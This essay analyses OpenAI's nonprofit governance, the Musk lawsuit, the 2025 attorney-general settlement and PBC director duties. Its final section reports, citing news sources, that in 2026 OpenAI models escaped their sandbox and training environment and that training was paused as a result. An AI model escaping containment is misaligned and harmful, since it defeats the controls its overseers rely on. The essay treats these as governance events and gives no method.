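A charity's board can sue a director or officer who has harmed it, and California's nonprofit code also lets a single director sue over a breach of charitable trust. At OpenAI, where the directors choose one another, a director who did so would be taking colleagues to court.

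Donors can rarely sue. Brian Quinn, who teaches corporate law at Boston College, told Fortune (2024) that there is very little legal basis for a claim once the charity has the money. "All those cases fail," he said. The rule protects charities from donors who regret their gifts, but it also leaves enforcement mostly to elected officials, who may not want to upset a large employer. The preamble to California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI mentions the thousands of jobs the company has created and its "over a billion dollars" of economic impact on the state.

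### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk tried to get around the rule on donors. Lipton's "sour grapes" remark concerned his first suit, which he filed in a California state court in early 2024 and dropped that June. He sued again in federal court in August. He had given OpenAI $38 million according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, or $44.6 million according to Fortune. He said OpenAI had promised to use the money to remain a nonprofit. A donor who attaches terms to a gift may create a charitable trust, and can then complain that the terms were broken, not just that the charity was badly managed.

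In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but she moved the trial up to that fall. Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the ruling was worse for OpenAI than it looked. Even if OpenAI eventually won, a long dispute could be expensive, because it could run past October 2026, when investors could start asking for their $6.6 billion back. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that reading. The post has held up better, since the trial slipped to April 2026 and OpenAI had finished restructuring by then.

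Musk now wanted the court to undo the restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up wrongful gains, which his expert put at between $79 billion and $135 billion (Compass Lexecon, 2026). The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that jurors heard three weeks of testimony on subjects including Greg Brockman's journal and robotic armies. On May 18, they decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

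The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the result a substantive decision.

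Savitt has a point, since time limits protect people who have relied on unchallenged decisions, and OpenAI had been raising money from investors since 2019. But time limits work badly when a charity changes gradually, because a donor who sues at the first sign of drift has little evidence and may miss the deadline by waiting for more. So even donors whom a court is willing to hear can't be relied on to enforce a charity's mission.

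### The plan to end nonprofit control

The attorneys general achieved more without going to trial. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's December 2024 announcement that a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

OpenAI argued mainly that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares rather than a stake in a unique structure. The evidence supports this. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* cites a projection that OpenAI would burn through $115 billion by 2029, and SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on removing the caps. OpenAI also expected the nonprofit to become one of the richest charities in history.

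There was also a mission-based argument that if OpenAI could not afford to compete, its nonprofit would have full control over a laboratory that no longer mattered. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations opposing the plan had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* takes the letter to show that OpenAI feared anything that might slow its fundraising more than the influence of profit. That may be so, but a charity whose work depends on very expensive research has good reason to worry about money.

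The critics replied that "building AGI is not its mission", as Not For Private Gain (2025) put it in April. The mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and the nonprofit pursued it by controlling the company. ProMarket similarly describes controlling how OpenAI developed AI as the nonprofit's primary purpose. If this is right, no price would have been high enough to justify giving up that control. A charity set up to protect a forest can't sell it to a logging company, even at a fair price, and give the money to hospitals. Critics of the plan wrote in Bloomberg Law that the conditions under which a charity may abandon its purposes probably did not exist here.

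I think the critics had the better legal argument, although OpenAI may have been right about the money. Lipton's 2025 press comments are consistent with both views. The remark that investors would want a large return under any legal form also suggests that a new form might make it easier to raise money without making investors less demanding.

Jennings had begun a review in October 2024, and her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the charity. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* suggests that this phrase was a euphemism for a confrontation,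 which public pressure may have helped bring about. Neither official had to sue. OpenAI needed investors to believe the deal was secure, so an objection from either one would have been a serious problem.

### What a PBC's directors owe

The nonprofit would now control a PBC instead of an LLC. This worried some of the same critics, because a PBC's directors must balance its public benefit against shareholders' returns. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer warns that by default such directors cannot put the public interest ahead of profit, even if they and the controlling shareholder want to. In the *Lawfare* podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (presented by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Page Hedley, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letter, similarly says that a nonprofit must put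 its purpose first and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't, while a PBC only has to balance its purpose against shareholders' returns.

Whitmer is right about the wording of the duty, but the duty is probably less strict in practice. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve their decision. A board would very likely satisfy the duty whether it gave the public benefit a great deal of weight or very little.

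Few people could challenge either board. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public whose only stake is an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on an exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is not yet listed, so the 2% threshold applies. At the $852 billion valuation reported by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, that stake would cost about $17 billion. Whitmer also points out that no shareholder has successfully sued to enforce a PBC's public mission in any reported case.

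### What the attorneys general obtained

The October 2025 settlement changes these defaults considerably. Jennings set out her conditions in a public statement, and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models, and it can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings.

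The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, though neither document describes that power as exclusive. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets. It also needs that approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock.

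The Foundation's own directors are best placed to rewrite the arrangement. They can give up the Class N shares. They must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a new mission for the PBC, but the agreement doesn't give Bonta a veto, so he would have to persuade a judge. Three weeks is enough time to ask for an injunction, and the Foundation must pay for any experts he needs to review the change. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

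Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. One, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because nobody can point to a time when the charity made the business follow its values. That overlooks Altman's dismissal, whatever its motives, though most of the directors who voted for it have left. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* see many ways in which the for-profit company could end up in charge.

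The overlap between the two boards seems to me the most serious of these. The settlement requires only two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the PBC's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to comply. The others serve on both boards and so supervise themselves. They must take annual training on their duties to the mission, and the PBC's own compliance chief helps provide that training.

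The public also lost the profit caps, which Obsolete says might eventually have delivered trillions of dollars to the nonprofit. In return, the Foundation got about 26% of the PBC's stock, which pays off even if OpenAI is only an ordinary success. Financially, the exchange is good for the charity if OpenAI becomes another very large technology company, but terrible if AGI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI predicted in 2019.

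### A delay that costs $10 billion

Suppose OpenAI has a finished model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Fixing the problem would take a year and cost investors $10 billion.

Under the old operating agreement, the nonprofit's directors could delay releasing the model because the mission took precedence over profit and investors had no claim to the lost earnings. If the directors released it anyway, an attorney general could in theory have sued, but would have had to overcome the deference courts give to boards.

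The directors of a standard PBC would have to weigh the $10 billion against the danger. A court would almost certainly let them delay the release. It would probably also let them release the model, unless the danger was so plain that no sensible person would have done so. But shareholders elect the board, and those who disliked the delay could vote for directors who would move faster next time.

At OpenAI Group PBC, the directors would have to ignore the $10 billion. If they wanted to release the model regardless, the safety committee could stop them, and the Foundation could replace them. On paper this is at least as protective as the old agreement. As a 26% owner, the Foundation would bear about $2.6 billion of the loss, but the committee's members are not allowed to consider that either.

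The answer changes if the directors worry that the model will put a million people out of work. Under the old agreement, they could have delayed for that reason too, because the mission covered all of AGI's effects on humanity. Under the new terms, someone has to decide whether mass unemployment is a "safety and security" issue. If it isn't, the PBC's directors go back to balancing interests and can weigh the $10 billion again. Management will often be the first to describe a problem, so its description may strongly influence that decision.

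### Two pauses and a share offering

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. On September 20, another model escaped its training environment through a gap in the network filtering, which led to the second pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

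Heath and TechSpot attribute these decisions to OpenAI, which could mean the managers, either board or the safety committee. Who acted matters because a pause tests the Foundation's power only if the managers wanted to continue. Both escapes also happened before any release. The committee oversees "model development" as well as deployment, so its authority probably covers training, but the only power to halt that the settlement specifies applies to releases.

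A share offering would put a different kind of pressure on the arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but in September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

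The Foundation would not lose control just because OpenAI sold new shares. Raising $20 billion at that valuation would shrink a 26% stake only to about 25.6%, and the Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake. New investors could not choose the board unless the Foundation agreed. They could sell their shares, however, and a falling share price would make it harder for OpenAI to raise money and pay staff in stock, which would put pressure on the Foundation's directors even though the Foundation kept its voting power.

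A listing would also let far more people sue, because stockholders could challenge how the directors balance competing interests with $2 million of stock between them instead of about $17 billion. Some might sue to defend the mission, and others because the directors had given it too much weight, although the PBC's charter should defeat that second claim on matters of safety and security.
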